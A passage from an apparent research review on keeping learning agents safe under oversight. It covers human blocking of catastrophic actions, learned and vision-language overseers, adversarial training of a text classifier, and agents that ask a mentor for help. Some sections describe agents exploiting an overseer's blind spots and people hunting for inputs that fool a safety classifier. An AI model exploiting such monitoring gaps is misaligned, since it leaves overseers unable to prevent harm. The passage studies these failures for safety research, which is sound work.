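This is the most favourable case, since it assumes that nobody dies. To measure a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20 per cent, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, far enough for 96 deaths. To have a good chance of showing that they are 20 per cent safer than humans, they would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. The distances are much shorter for less serious harm. Showing that a fleet with no injuries matches the human rate of reported injuries would take 3.9 million miles, or two months. Kalra and Paddock note that cars become harder to assess as they improve, because failures become rare. The careful Pong agent is hard to assess for the same reason.

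Robotaxis have since driven about as far as the lowest of these estimates for deaths. Waymo, the largest American operator, counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* reports that the company added 50 million of those miles in three months. At that rate, it must have passed 275 million soon afterwards. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had on the same streets.

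However, these miles don't amount to the proof that RAND described. They included at least one death, that of a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025 and fell into the path of another vehicle, according to an Arizona news report, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, and Clubic notes that the company does not yet have enough miles to analyse deaths separately. Most importantly, the cars drove this distance after their release, with nobody at the wheel. Kalra and Paddock had concluded that test-driving could not supply the evidence before release and that developers would also need other methods, such as simulation, scenario tests and pilot schemes, which might still not settle whether the cars were safe. Waymo could afford the mileage partly because it no longer had to pay a person to watch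 every mile.

### Which terms can come down?

Hiring more people shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total hours of labour. Blocking has to happen live, so extra people help only if there are extra copies of the agent to watch. With ten copies of the careful Pong agent, the 110 days would shrink to 11, but the total would still be about 2,700 hours. In the real world, each copy would also need its own car or robot.

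Faster learning can either reduce or increase the human labour. If an agent reached every room of Montezuma's Revenge in 10 million frames instead of 100 million, the human would have a tenth as much to watch. But the agent would also learn to avoid catastrophes sooner, and Saunders and colleagues warn that this may increase the human time. Faster learning saves labour when the human spends most of the time waiting for the agent to reach a danger, but adds labour when the classifier still needs more examples.

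Staging dangers saves by far the most labour, because it reduces ρ directly. If half of all observations were catastrophes, the human could label 120 catastrophes in about three minutes at Pong's speed, and could test an overseer on 3,000 in 80 minutes. The 110 days and the 7.6 years are mostly time spent waiting for an agent to make mistakes on its own. Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that explore aggressively at first, or that learn in a simulator to seek out catastrophes. Xu and colleagues add that old logs containing catastrophes could supply examples.

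This saving is limited because people can only stage the dangers they have thought of. A perfect score on 3,000 staged catastrophes does not bound the miss rate for the ones the agent discovers for itself. If the staging takes place in the real environment, each extra attempt also gives the human another chance to make a mistake. A simulator or a log avoids that risk, but only for dangers it reproduces accurately.

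A classifier that learns from fewer examples would reduce k. One proposal is for the human to explain why an action is catastrophic as well as block it. This takes longer per catastrophe, but the extra time is small compared with the minutes or hours already spent finding each one. If a ten-second explanation halved the number of examples needed in Pong, the human phase would fall from 4.4 hours to 2.4. The 2017 study did not test whether explanations would help that much.

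The time per label can be reduced the least. Xu and colleagues worked at about 0.1 seconds per label because the only danger was an obstacle the human could see without having to work anything out. Going from 0.8 seconds to 0.1 saves a factor of eight, while the two Pong ratios differ by a factor of 600. Harder judgements would take longer than 0.8 seconds.

Human speed also limits where the scheme can work, however few examples the classifier needs. An agent that makes ten decisions a second would have to run at an eighth of its normal speed if the person overseeing it needs 0.8 seconds for each decision. A simulation can be slowed down this way, though 100 million decisions would then take two and a half years instead of four months. Saunders and colleagues rule out physical tasks that are too fast for a person to follow.

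## Can a learned overseer replace the human?

A neural network can judge an action in milliseconds, so a learned overseer could take over the long hours of watching and work at speeds no person can follow. Since 2017, researchers have tried to make such overseers more reliable by adding learned models of the world, examples designed to fool the overseer and, most recently, large pretrained models. These additions have made catastrophes much rarer, but some still occur in all but the simplest environments.

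### Two kinds of error

*Recall* is the share of catastrophic actions that an overseer blocks, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. An overseer with 99 per cent recall can still allow several catastrophes over a long training run. The Pong agent of Saunders and colleagues still attempted a catastrophe about once in 100,000 frames after it had mastered the game. At that rate, it would make about 1,000 attempts over 100 million frames, and the overseer would fail to block about ten of them.

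The true number could be far higher if the agent benefits from the overseer's mistakes, as it did in Road Runner. Suppose the overseer misses only one kind of catastrophe, which at first makes up 1 per cent of the catastrophes the agent attempts. Once the agent attempts little else, the overseer's recall falls from 99 per cent to nearly zero, even though the overseer has not changed.

An overseer that blocks every action has perfect recall. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) reports one that came close to blocking everything. It caught every catastrophic action in its test set, but only 52 per cent of its blocks were justified and its overall accuracy was 55 per cent. These figures imply that it also blocked nearly nine in ten harmless actions.

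### Adding a model of the world

Prakash's group wanted to reduce the human time that the Atari scheme needs. They used two small grid worlds where an agent has to reach a goal without stepping into fire or water. Their system first learns a *dynamics model*, a network that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. A planner tries out random sequences of moves in this model and carries out the first move of the best one. After 200 episodes, a model-free agent gets its starting policy from the planner's successful runs and trains for another 1,000 episodes. A person blocks dangerous moves for at most the first 1,000 steps, then a learned overseer takes over. At the speed of the Pong labelling, 1,000 steps take about 13 minutes.

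The overseer needed 500 labelled steps to reach 78 per cent accuracy when it learned from the planner's behaviour, compared with 1,000 when it learned from a model-free agent's. The table shows the number of catastrophes during training.

| Agent | Grid with fire | Island with water |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free, no overseer | 162 | 188 |
| Model-free, with overseer | 54 | 157 |
| Planner first, no overseer | 49 | 100 |
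| Planner first, with overseer | 7 | 22 |

In both worlds, starting with a planner prevented more catastrophes than adding an overseer to a model-free agent. The island results are another reason to distrust held-out tests. After 1,000 steps, the overseer trained on the planner's behaviour had 100 per cent recall on test data, yet the agent ended up in the water 22 times.

"Look Before You Leap" (Xu et al.) uses the dynamics model for the blocking itself. Before each action, the system predicts several steps of the agent's current policy, and the overseer scores every predicted state. If the highest score exceeds a threshold, a planner substitutes a safer action. One test task shows why looking ahead helps. A puck moves at up to 0.025 units per step but can change its speed by only 0.002 per step, so it needs 13 steps to stop from full speed. An overseer that examines only the next move would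 detect an obstacle too late to stop the puck.

For comparison, Xu and colleagues ran the Atari scheme with the same overseer and substitute actions, but without looking ahead. It worked in the task where the puck could stop in a single step and failed in the other four. Looking ahead reduced catastrophes in all five tasks, but to almost zero only in the two puck tasks and not in those with a jointed arm or a four-legged walker. It takes extra computing rather than extra labels, though someone has to know the task well enough to choose how many steps to predict.

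### Uncertainty and renewed oversight

An overseer would be safer if it could detect unfamiliar situations. A common way to estimate unfamiliarity is to train several networks on the same task and measure how much they disagree. Xu and colleagues train four overseer networks with different starting weights and average their scores, which can hide a danger that one network detects if the other three are confident there is none. Blocking an action whenever any of the four flags it would be safer but would produce more false positives. Either way, all four learn from one person's labels, so a mistake in the labels can cause errors in all of them.

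Their system also gives the agent a bonus for visiting states where its dynamics models disagree, since it has the most to learn there. The bonus shrinks where the overseer predicts danger. The bonus speeds up learning, but it also draws the agent towards unfamiliar states, where the overseer is most likely to be wrong.

Measuring disagreement between networks takes little compute, but responding to it takes human time. Saunders and colleagues proposed bringing the person back for another round of labelling. Without a dependable alarm, these rounds have to follow a fixed schedule. If a person labelled 20,000 decisions after every million frames, and each round took 4.4 hours as in Pong, 50 million frames would require 220 hours of labelling. An agent that found a loophole at a random moment between rounds could exploit it for an average of half a million frames before the person returned.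 At the death rate under the first Road Runner overseer, that would mean about 1,000 deaths.

### Teaching the agent as well

A person's interventions can also teach the agent what to do. Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018), in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, tried this with a simulated drone that had to land on a small platform. Four participants first flew the drone, and a network learned to imitate them. The network then flew while a participant watched and took the controls whenever it went wrong. Each correction became new training data. The method used neither a reward nor a learned overseer.

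The drone landed successfully 90 per cent of the time after 10 demonstrations and 10 supervised flights, compared with 76 per cent after 20 demonstrations. Training on corrections alone did worst, because the network started out flying at random. The combined method probably did better because skilled pilots rarely get into trouble, so their demonstrations contain few examples of how to recover.

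The combined method also used 38 per cent fewer human control samples. At the drone's rate of 10.5 actions a second, participants controlled it for about two and a half minutes instead of four. But as Goecks and colleagues acknowledge, participants had to watch the drone at all times, so the method saved almost no watching time. It may still help a learned overseer indirectly, since an agent that starts with a competent policy attempts fewer catastrophic actions. However, a drone that misses one landing in ten still needs a human or a learned overseer to stop it.

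### Feedback on imagined accidents

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) let people judge dangerous behaviour in a learned simulator before it happened anywhere else. Their agent had a first-person view of a three-dimensional arena, where it had to eat three apples without falling off the edge.

Twenty contractors first explored the arena for eight hours each while trying to avoid the edge. A dynamics model learned from their 15,000 runs to predict the video that would follow any sequence of actions. The researchers used it to generate short clips of imagined behaviour, and a contractor drew a curve for each clip showing how good or bad every moment was. The researchers then trained a *reward model* on these curves to give such scores. For a second round, the program searched for action sequences that the reward model rated especially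 high or low, and the contractor judged those clips too. This exposes mistakes in the reward model that an agent could exploit, before the agent acts in the real arena. The finished agent used both models to plan its moves.

A standard model-free agent learned to eat all three apples, but fell off the edge more than 900 times even in its best case. The agent trained with imagined feedback ate two apples on average, with 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training. Contractors caused all of those events by making mistakes while exploring. When the researchers removed the unsafe runs and repeated the training, the finished agent was about as safe as before, so the models didn't need real accidents to learn from.

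Of the 170 hours of human work, 160 went into exploration and ten into judging clips. The method in effect replaces part of the live intervention with judging clips, which is much easier to organise because nobody has to react in time and the clips can be judged later. Exploration can't be put off in the same way. Somebody has to operate in the real environment without causing an accident, and Rahtz and colleagues point out that few people can do this in a task such as flying a helicopter.

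Some dangers are hard to predict from safe data. An agent can approach a cliff gradually, but a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe the moment it opens its grip. Practising with plastic cups might help. The method also relies on people recognising danger when they see it, and nobody had yet tried it on a physical robot.

### Paying people to fool the classifier

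Another way to repair an overseer is to search for its mistakes and train it on them, which researchers call *adversarial training*. The best measurements come from a text filter in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). A language model wrote the next sentence of a story, and a classifier had to reject any sentence in which a character was injured. Fictional injuries harm nobody, but the researchers treated each one the classifier missed as a catastrophe.

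The classifier was first trained on about 166,000 labelled examples, then attacked in three rounds and retrained after each. In the first round, contractors wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier accepted as safe. In the second, a language model paraphrased those passages to produce more. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements.

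The training made the classifier harder to fool. Without the tool, contractors needed 20 minutes on average to find a mistake in the original classifier and 44 minutes in the final one. With the tool, the average rose from 13 minutes to 26. The remaining mistakes were also somewhat less serious, although the researchers could still find missed cases of direct injury when they attacked the classifier themselves.

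On ordinary examples, the adversarial training made no measurable difference. Of the 2,447 injurious passages in the test set, the classifier missed two before the three rounds of training and two after. The classifier may have improved, but the test was too small to show it. By the usual statistical standard, two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true miss rate as high as 1 in 390. Even this test took more than 200,000 human judgements, because only 2.4 per cent of its 100,033 passages were injurious and at least two people labelled each passage.

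Finding mistakes also takes a lot of human time. The third round added 4,904 passages to the training data, of which about 3,000 were injurious. If each of those took between 13 and 26 minutes, the contractors spent roughly 660 to 1,300 hours on them. Each mistake also takes longer to find as the classifier improves, much as an overseer takes more human time to train when its agent is careful.

The project originally aimed to build a system that never produced an injurious sentence as far as anyone could tell (dmz, 2022, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*). It didn't achieve this, and its task was in one respect easier than an agent's overseer would face, because the story writer was a fixed model that didn't learn from the filter's mistakes. An agent that makes ten proposals a second would make as many as there were in the whole test set in under three hours. At the test's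 rates, two catastrophes would get past the filter in that time, and the agent could then learn to repeat them.

### The price of blocking too much

The text filter was reliable largely because its threshold was very strict. It rejected any sentence with an injury score above about 0.2 per cent, so it also rejected a quarter of the harmless ones. These extra rejections mattered very little, because the language model could write another sentence. It usually needed two or three attempts, and readers liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. Ziegler and colleagues caution that such strict thresholds may not work as well in other tasks.

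An agent on a road or in a factory often has fewer alternatives. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with only one useful action, and the overseer wrongly blocks a quarter of useful actions, independently. The agent can then complete only 6 per cent of such tasks (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06). With a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, it can complete 60 per cent. Training the agent for longer won't help with the rest, because the overseer will block the same useful action every time.

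False positives also distort what the agent learns. In the Atari scheme, each block brings a penalty, so the agent learns to avoid harmless actions that the overseer has mistaken for dangerous ones. Xu and colleagues measured a related effect by enlarging the area around an obstacle in which their agent received a heavy penalty. The agent learned more slowly as the area grew, and past a certain size, enlarging it further did not reduce catastrophes.

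How much over-blocking is tolerable depends mainly on whether the agent still has a good alternative. In Pong, the paddle has plenty of room above the forbidden zone. In a second version of the apple arena, Rahtz and colleagues put blocks that the agent must not touch on the way to the apples. An overseer that kept the agent well away from the blocks would also have kept it away from the apples.

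### Vision-language models as overseers

Recent robots often use *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These robots can attempt so many tasks that a separate phase of human supervision for each would be impractical. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains such a robot policy by reinforcement learning in a learned video model of the world. One component estimates whether the robot is about to complete its task, and another predicts the chance of contact at each step from the robot's proposed actions. Collisions during training can therefore happen in the video model instead of the real world. However, contact is only a rough proxy for harm, since a robot could drop medicine into somebody's drink without touching anything it shouldn't.

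A *vision-language model*, trained on large numbers of images and texts, might recognise such dangers without any new human labels. *HazardArena* (2026) tests this with a judge that receives a camera image and a written description of what the robot plans to do. If the judge allows the action, the robot carries it out unchanged. Otherwise, it carries out a refusal action. The test used a smaller and a larger Qwen model as judges.

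| Judge | Information | Unsafe scenes blocked | Safe scenes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller (7B) | Image and text | 87% | 15% |
| Smaller (7B) | Text only | 100% | 30% |
| Smaller (7B) | Image only | 100% | 100% |
| Larger (32B) | Image and text | 83% | 14% |
| Larger (32B) | Text only | 92% | 25% |
| Larger (32B) | Image only | 24% | 13% |

With both kinds of information, the judges let through 13 to 17 per cent of unsafe scenes, while the text filter missed less than 0.1 per cent of injuries. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the filter was trained on many labelled examples of a single kind of harm. A larger judge did no better. It identified the danger of a metal utensil near a power socket, but gave a robot throwing away valuables a risk score of only 0.1 and allowed it.

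The image-only results are the most worrying for reinforcement learning. Without the written description, the smaller judge refused everything and the larger one missed three-quarters of the dangers. A model-free agent that outputs motor commands doesn't describe its plans in words, so another program would have to infer them and could get them wrong. Two papers from the autumn of 2026 raise similar doubts in their subtitles. *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (2026) is subtitled "A Frozen Vision-Language Safety Score Measures Its Caption Bank". A caption bank is the set of written descriptions that such a model compares with an image. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) is subtitled "Safety Gains Without Anticipation". A signal that doesn't detect danger in advance may still be useful as a penalty during training, but an overseer has to recognise the danger before the agent acts.

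Models stronger than these two Qwen judges would probably miss fewer dangers, but they may answer too slowly for a moving robot. At the error rates in *HazardArena*, a person would still have to watch the robot the whole time, and also handle a refusal in about one of every seven safe scenes.

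## Can the agent ask for help only when it needs it?

A learned overseer is most likely to fail in situations unlike its training data. Nobody knows when these will come up, so a person has to keep watching. If the agent could recognise such situations, it could call the person only then. The person would be free between calls, and the calls would become rarer as the agent learned.

To ask for help only when it needs it, the agent has to recognise an unfamiliar situation before acting in it, without any experience of that situation. Failing to ask for help is also worse than making a mistake under supervision, because nobody is watching.

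### A mentor and a product of small risks

Plaut and colleagues turned the idea into a mathematical model in "Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help". At each of T time steps, the agent observes its situation x, which consists of n numerical features. It then either chooses an action y itself or asks a *mentor*, who has a fixed policy and chooses for it. Every action has a payoff μ(x, y) between 0 and 1, the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe if none has happened before. The chance of surviving the whole run is the product of the payoffs:

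P(no catastrophe) = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Small risks add up quickly over many steps. At a risk of one in a million per step, the agent has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million steps. To have a 99 per cent chance of surviving 100 million steps, it has to keep the average risk per step to about one in ten billion.

Regret in this model is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. Total regret should go to zero as T grows, which is much stricter than the usual requirement that average regret per step go to zero. The number of queries should also grow more slowly than T, so that the agent asks for help on a shrinking share of steps. An agent with a careless mentor can meet both goals and still cause a catastrophe, and Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that lack a reliably safe mentor.

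The agent never observes the payoffs, just as a driver who gets home safely doesn't learn how likely a crash was. It learns only what the mentor did. To use that advice in other situations it needs an assumption, which the paper calls *local generalization*:

|μ(x, πᵐ(x)) − μ(x, πᵐ(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

Here πᵐ(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and L is a constant. In words, if the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar situation x′, its chance of survival changes by at most L times the distance between the two situations.

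A mentor has an easier job than the overseers in the Atari study, who had to judge the agent's proposals. Cohen and Hutter (2020) point out in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that a person may not recognise that a strange sequence of actions will end in disaster, but can still be trusted not to carry it out by accident.

### Why rare questions are not enough in general

Plaut and colleagues first prove that if an algorithm's rate of asking for help falls to zero as T grows, its worst-case expected regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the agent is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

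The proof constructs an environment in which the agent has to guess. Each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. The range from 0 to 1 consists of f equal sections. In each section, one action is safe and the other carries a small risk that rises from zero at the edges to L/(2f) in the middle. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the right action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. Advice about one section therefore contains no information about the others.

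Suppose there are a million sections and 100 million steps, L is 1, and the agent asks 10,000 questions. The agent asks nothing in at least 99 per cent of the sections, so it has to guess there, and it is wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess adds an average risk of only one in four million, but after about 50 million of them, the agent's chance of having survived is about e^(−12.5), or four in a million.

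The proof works only if the number of sections grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of steps. With fewer sections than questions, the agent could ask about every section. With as many sections as steps, wrong guesses would carry so little risk that the agent would survive at least 61 per cent of the time (for L = 1). Such a number always exists if the rate of asking falls to zero.

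The theorem rules out a single guarantee that covers every environment with local generalization, including those where the right action changes a million times along a single feature. Most mentors presumably follow simpler policies than that, so an agent that rarely asks for help may still work.

### An algorithm that becomes self-sufficient

The positive theorem also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is not too hard to learn. This difficulty has two standard measures. The *VC dimension* is the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of actions. The *Littlestone dimension* is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on even the best learner by choosing the situations one at a time.

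Suppose a mentor brakes whenever the gap to the car in front is shorter than some distance that the agent doesn't know. The class of such policies, one for each possible distance, has a VC dimension of 1, because no policy in it brakes at a long gap but not at a shorter one. Its Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can always choose another gap between the longest one where the mentor is known to brake and the shortest one where the mentor is known not to. The adversary can't choose gaps that precisely if the situations are partly random. The theorem therefore requires either a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension and situations random enough that no small region is too likely.

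The algorithm starts with a finite list of candidate policies that approximates the class, all with equal weight. At random moments, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently. At other times, it picks a candidate at random according to the weights and looks up that candidate's action. It takes the action only if the mentor has chosen it in a stored situation within a certain distance of the present one. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and stores the answer.

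The random questions keep the number of wrong actions low, and the distance check limits the risk from each one. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the settings in the proof allow roughly 460 wrong actions with one feature and 100 million steps. Each wrong action adds less than five in a million to the chance of a catastrophe, and together they add about 0.2 percentage points.

### How many questions is that?

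With these settings, the number of queries grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), and the regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)). The table applies these formulas to 100 million steps, again without constants and logarithms. The working time is based on a person answering each query in 0.8 seconds, as in the Pong experiment.

| Features | Queries | Working time | Added risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
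| 1 | 4.6 million | 1,000 hours | 0.2% |
| 3 | 27 million | 6,000 hours | 7% |
| 10 | 65 million | 14,300 hours | 42% |

Human time here depends on the number of different situations, which grows very quickly as features are added, whereas in the labour formula for learned overseers it depends on how rarely the agent attempts a catastrophe. Ten features are very few compared with the 12,288 numbers in a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, although a good encoding might summarise the image in far fewer.

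These formulas are upper bounds. The share of steps with a query goes to zero for every environment and mentor that meet the assumptions, but another algorithm might need fewer queries. The formulas also can't be used to predict the number of queries for a particular T, because the factors left out of the table can be large. Including the logarithm of 100 million, which is about 18, raises the bound for one feature to 85 million queries. For ten features, the bound rises above the number of steps, so it sets no limit. The bound on the added risk for ten features also rises above 100 per cent and stays there until T reaches about 10⁴².

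The algorithm asks its random questions at a fixed rate, 4.6 per cent of steps for one feature and 64 per cent for ten, so it would actually ask about as many questions as the table shows, however easy the environment turned out to be. Many of them would concern situations it had already learned about.

### Reward as well as survival

An agent can avoid many catastrophes by doing nothing useful. In "Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help", Plaut and colleagues extend the result to agents that must also collect reward, in environments where actions have permanent effects and nobody resets the agent. Regret is now the mentor's total reward minus the agent's, with each following its own path from the same start. If the mentor goes to Heaven in "Heaven or Hell" and the agent goes to Hell, regret grows at every later step.

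The proof shows that an algorithm that avoids catastrophe in the earlier model will also collect nearly as much reward as the mentor. One can define a catastrophe as entering a worse part of the environment than the mentor would have reached. The agent never sees the payoffs, so it behaves the same way under any definition, and the guarantee covers all definitions at once. If the total chance of such a catastrophe is δ, the agent loses at most about δ × T in reward over T steps, because the reward per step is at most 1. The average loss per step therefore goes to zero if δ does.

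Earlier guarantees of this kind assumed a finite number of states, so an agent could eventually ask about every one. The new result does not need that assumption. Both the regret and the number of queries grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features. Over 100 million steps, this comes to about a million queries for one feature and 43 million for ten. The average loss is about 1 per cent of the maximum reward with one feature and 43 per cent with ten. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They think that starting from recorded demonstrations could reduce these numbers significantly, since the agent would no longer have to ask questions across the whole space.

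### Recognising the unfamiliar

Both algorithms depend on a reliable measure of how far the agent's present situation is from those it has asked about, though the agent doesn't need to know how to describe situations in terms of risk. Plaut and colleagues compare having such a measure to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they call a major open problem.

Raw sensor data are a poor basis for judging how unfamiliar a situation is. When a child steps out from behind a parked van, only a few pixels of a car's camera image change, whereas a cloud passing over the sun changes nearly all of them. A car that compared situations pixel by pixel would ask for help with the cloud and drive on towards the child. A neural network can learn a better description, but it learns from familiar situations and may discard the details that make a new one different. Plaut and colleagues give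 a medical example. Spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray usually carry similar risks of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, a suitable description would need to treat the two as far apart.

Designers will soon notice a detector that raises too many alarms, because each one takes up the person's time. If it raises too few, they may not notice until something goes wrong, because the agent carries on as normal. A stricter threshold helps only if the detector scores the dangerous situation as at least slightly unusual.

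### An agent that assumes the worst

Cohen and Hutter's agent uses Bayes' rule instead of distances. It starts with a large set of possible models of the world and updates the probability of each. It takes the most probable models until they cover a fixed share β of the total probability, such as 95 per cent, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models. To decide whether to ask for help, it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random according to their probabilities. It defers to the mentor if the modelled mentor's reward in that world would exceed the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case reward is zero.

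The agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of asking for help goes to zero. With β close enough to 1, the agent will also probably never be the first to cause any given event, even if nobody can describe the event in advance.

For any event E, such as an explosion, the proof uses a twin of the true world that is identical until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. As long as E has never happened, no observation can distinguish the twin from the true world, so the twin's probability relative to the true world never falls. If β is high enough to keep the twin among the models the agent considers, the worst case for any action that causes E is zero reward. The agent then either chooses another action or calls the mentor.

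However, β may have to be extremely high. If the twin starts with a probability of one in a million, the theorem guarantees 99 per cent safety only when the agent ignores no more than one part in 100 million of its total probability. Designers would also have trouble calculating the twin's probability for an event they hadn't thought of. The agent is computationally intractable except with very simple sets of models. The results also hold only in the limit, so they can't be used to calculate the number of queries in a finite run.

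This result is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the two concern different guarantees. Cohen and Hutter show that the agent eventually stops asking in each environment, however long that takes. The impossibility theorem concerns algorithms that limit their questions within T steps in all environments at once, and it allows the environment to become more complicated as T grows.

### A budget for interruptions

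Practical systems replace these guarantees with estimates. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna et al., 2021) presents a system for robots that learn by imitating a person and can hand over control when they need help. The system trains several copies of the robot's policy on different samples of the person's actions and estimates novelty by how much the copies disagree. It estimates risk as one minus the predicted chance, discounted for delay, that the robot will complete its task.

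The robot also estimates risk because a familiar situation can still be difficult. A robot that feeds people may have brought a spoon to someone's mouth many times, but the last few centimetres always require precision. The robot asks for help if either estimate exceeds its threshold. The user chooses how often the robot may ask, and the program sets the thresholds from the states the robot has already visited. If the user chooses 1 per cent, the program sets each threshold at the level that 1 per cent of those states exceeded.

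In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up a ring and place it over a peg. The table compares ThriftyDAgger with versions that each lack one of its two estimates, and with a method in which the person watches all the time and decides when to take over.

| Method | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| Novelty only | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
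| Risk only | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 |
| Person decides | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

On a physical surgical robot that had to thread a cable around four pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts alone and in all 15 with help. These are good results for so little training. However, by the 3/N rule, 20 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 15 per cent.

The budget limits how often the robot asks for help, but not how long the person then stays in control. In successful training episodes of the ring task, the person made 44 moves on average and the robot 60, an intervention rate of about 42 per cent. The rate was only 17 per cent when the person watched the robot and decided when to intervene. ThriftyDAgger removed the need to watch, but the person made more than twice the share of moves.

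The value of that exchange depends on what else the person could be doing. Ten participants each supervised three simulated robots. With ThriftyDAgger, participants also played a card-matching game, and the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session. When participants had to watch all three robots and had no game to play, the average was 5.1. Participants using ThriftyDAgger still controlled a robot for about half of each session. The robots also had to wait their turn for help, which is harmless when the task is putting a ring on a peg but could be dangerous at a busy junction.

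### Asking after getting stuck

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning. Its system, PAINT, learns to recognise states from which the agent can't recover by itself, such as when a robot has pushed an object off the table. The agent receives a penalty for entering such a state and calls a person when its classifier estimates that the chance of recovery is below 50 per cent. The person puts the object back and labels the agent's recent states as recoverable or not.

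The person only has to label a few states because once the agent reaches an irrecoverable state, every later state is irrecoverable too. The program finds the first irrecoverable state by having the person label the middle state of the sequence, then the middle state of the half that must contain it, and so on. For 100,000 steps, this takes about 17 labels. In a simulated maze, PAINT needed 3,260 labels for 200,000 states.

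In two simulated tasks with objects on a table, the agent called a person 80 times in one and 124 times in the other, or roughly once every 25,000 steps, and it called less often as training went on. Xie and colleagues report up to 15 times fewer interventions than with earlier methods. Nobody had to watch between calls, and the person could give the labels later.

But PAINT's agent usually calls after it has entered the irrecoverable state. The agent can't undo these states, but a person can, for example by picking up a fallen mug, and none of them is a catastrophe in the sense of Saunders and colleagues. The agent may take random actions for a while after predicting that it is stuck, to collect more examples for its classifier. The penalty makes it avoid these states later, much as intrinsic fear does, but it has to enter some first. Xie and colleagues also warn that if such states first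 appear late in training, the classifier may misclassify them as recoverable and delay the next call.

Simpler rules for when to ask can make things worse. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) had a home-built robot arm move a cube back and forth between a table and a tray. Under one rule, the robot called a person only when the cube was out of reach. Under another, it also called after two failures in a row. In 51 minutes of robot time, the second rule led to twice as many calls per success and saved no robot time. A failed attempt to put the cube in the tray was followed by a success in 8 of 13 cases, so a recent failure was little reason to expect another. However, most of the extra human time went on cubes that the robot had knocked out of reach, which called for a person under either rule. Five sessions are also too few to settle which rule is better. Telrandhe and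 Sharma propose putting a price on robot time, wear and human attention, so that the robot asks only when help is worth its cost. They have tried such a rule on the recorded data but not yet on the robot.

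## How much human time does learning on real robots take?

ThriftyDAgger and PAINT let a robot call a person when it needs one. In most robot learning with human takeovers, however, an operator sits beside the robot, watches every attempt and takes the controls when it gets stuck. Training for a single task usually takes from several minutes to two hours. One recent system has cut the operator's time at the controls to less than 1 per cent of training, but someone still has to be there for the rest.

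### How HIL-SERL works

HIL-SERL, a model-free system that Luo, Xu, Wu and Levine published in 2025, is the usual point of comparison. Training begins with an operator demonstrating the task, typically 10 to 20 times, by pushing and twisting a knob called a SpaceMouse to move the robot arm.

The robot then attempts the task by itself. If it seems about to fail or stops making progress, the operator takes over with the same knob, steers the robot back on course and lets go. The program saves every step in a buffer of online experience, and also copies the operator's steps into a second buffer with the demonstrations. Each training batch takes half its steps from each buffer, so at least half of the steps the network trains on are human-guided, even if the operator controls only 5 per cent of the robot's steps.

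A model-free agent can learn from steps it didn't choose because the update for Q(s, a) needs only the state, the action, the reward and the next state. Researchers call algorithms with this property *off-policy*.

A trained classifier gives a reward of 1 if the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise. This saves the operator from labelling every attempt, although someone has to supply the classifier's training examples. With such a sparse reward, a robot that explores at random may never succeed and so have nothing to learn from. The operator takes over mainly to help the robot reach successes, whereas the human in the Atari study stepped in only to prevent catastrophes.

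In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how many minutes HIL-SERL needed before it succeeded in 50 out of 50 tests. They compared HIL-SERL with their own system, AutoSERL, which makes the corrections automatically, and with SERL, the earlier version of HIL-SERL without live corrections.

| Task | HIL-SERL (minutes) | AutoSERL (minutes) | SERL's successes after AutoSERL's training time |
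|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a USB plug | 6 | 8 | 20 of 50 |
| Inserting a power plug | 8 | 8 | 0 of 50 |
| Hanging up a clothes hanger | 48 | 33 | 0 of 50 |
| Hanging up a correction tape | 60 | 25 | 6 of 50 |
| Hanging up a spoon | 70 | 35 | 0 of 50 |
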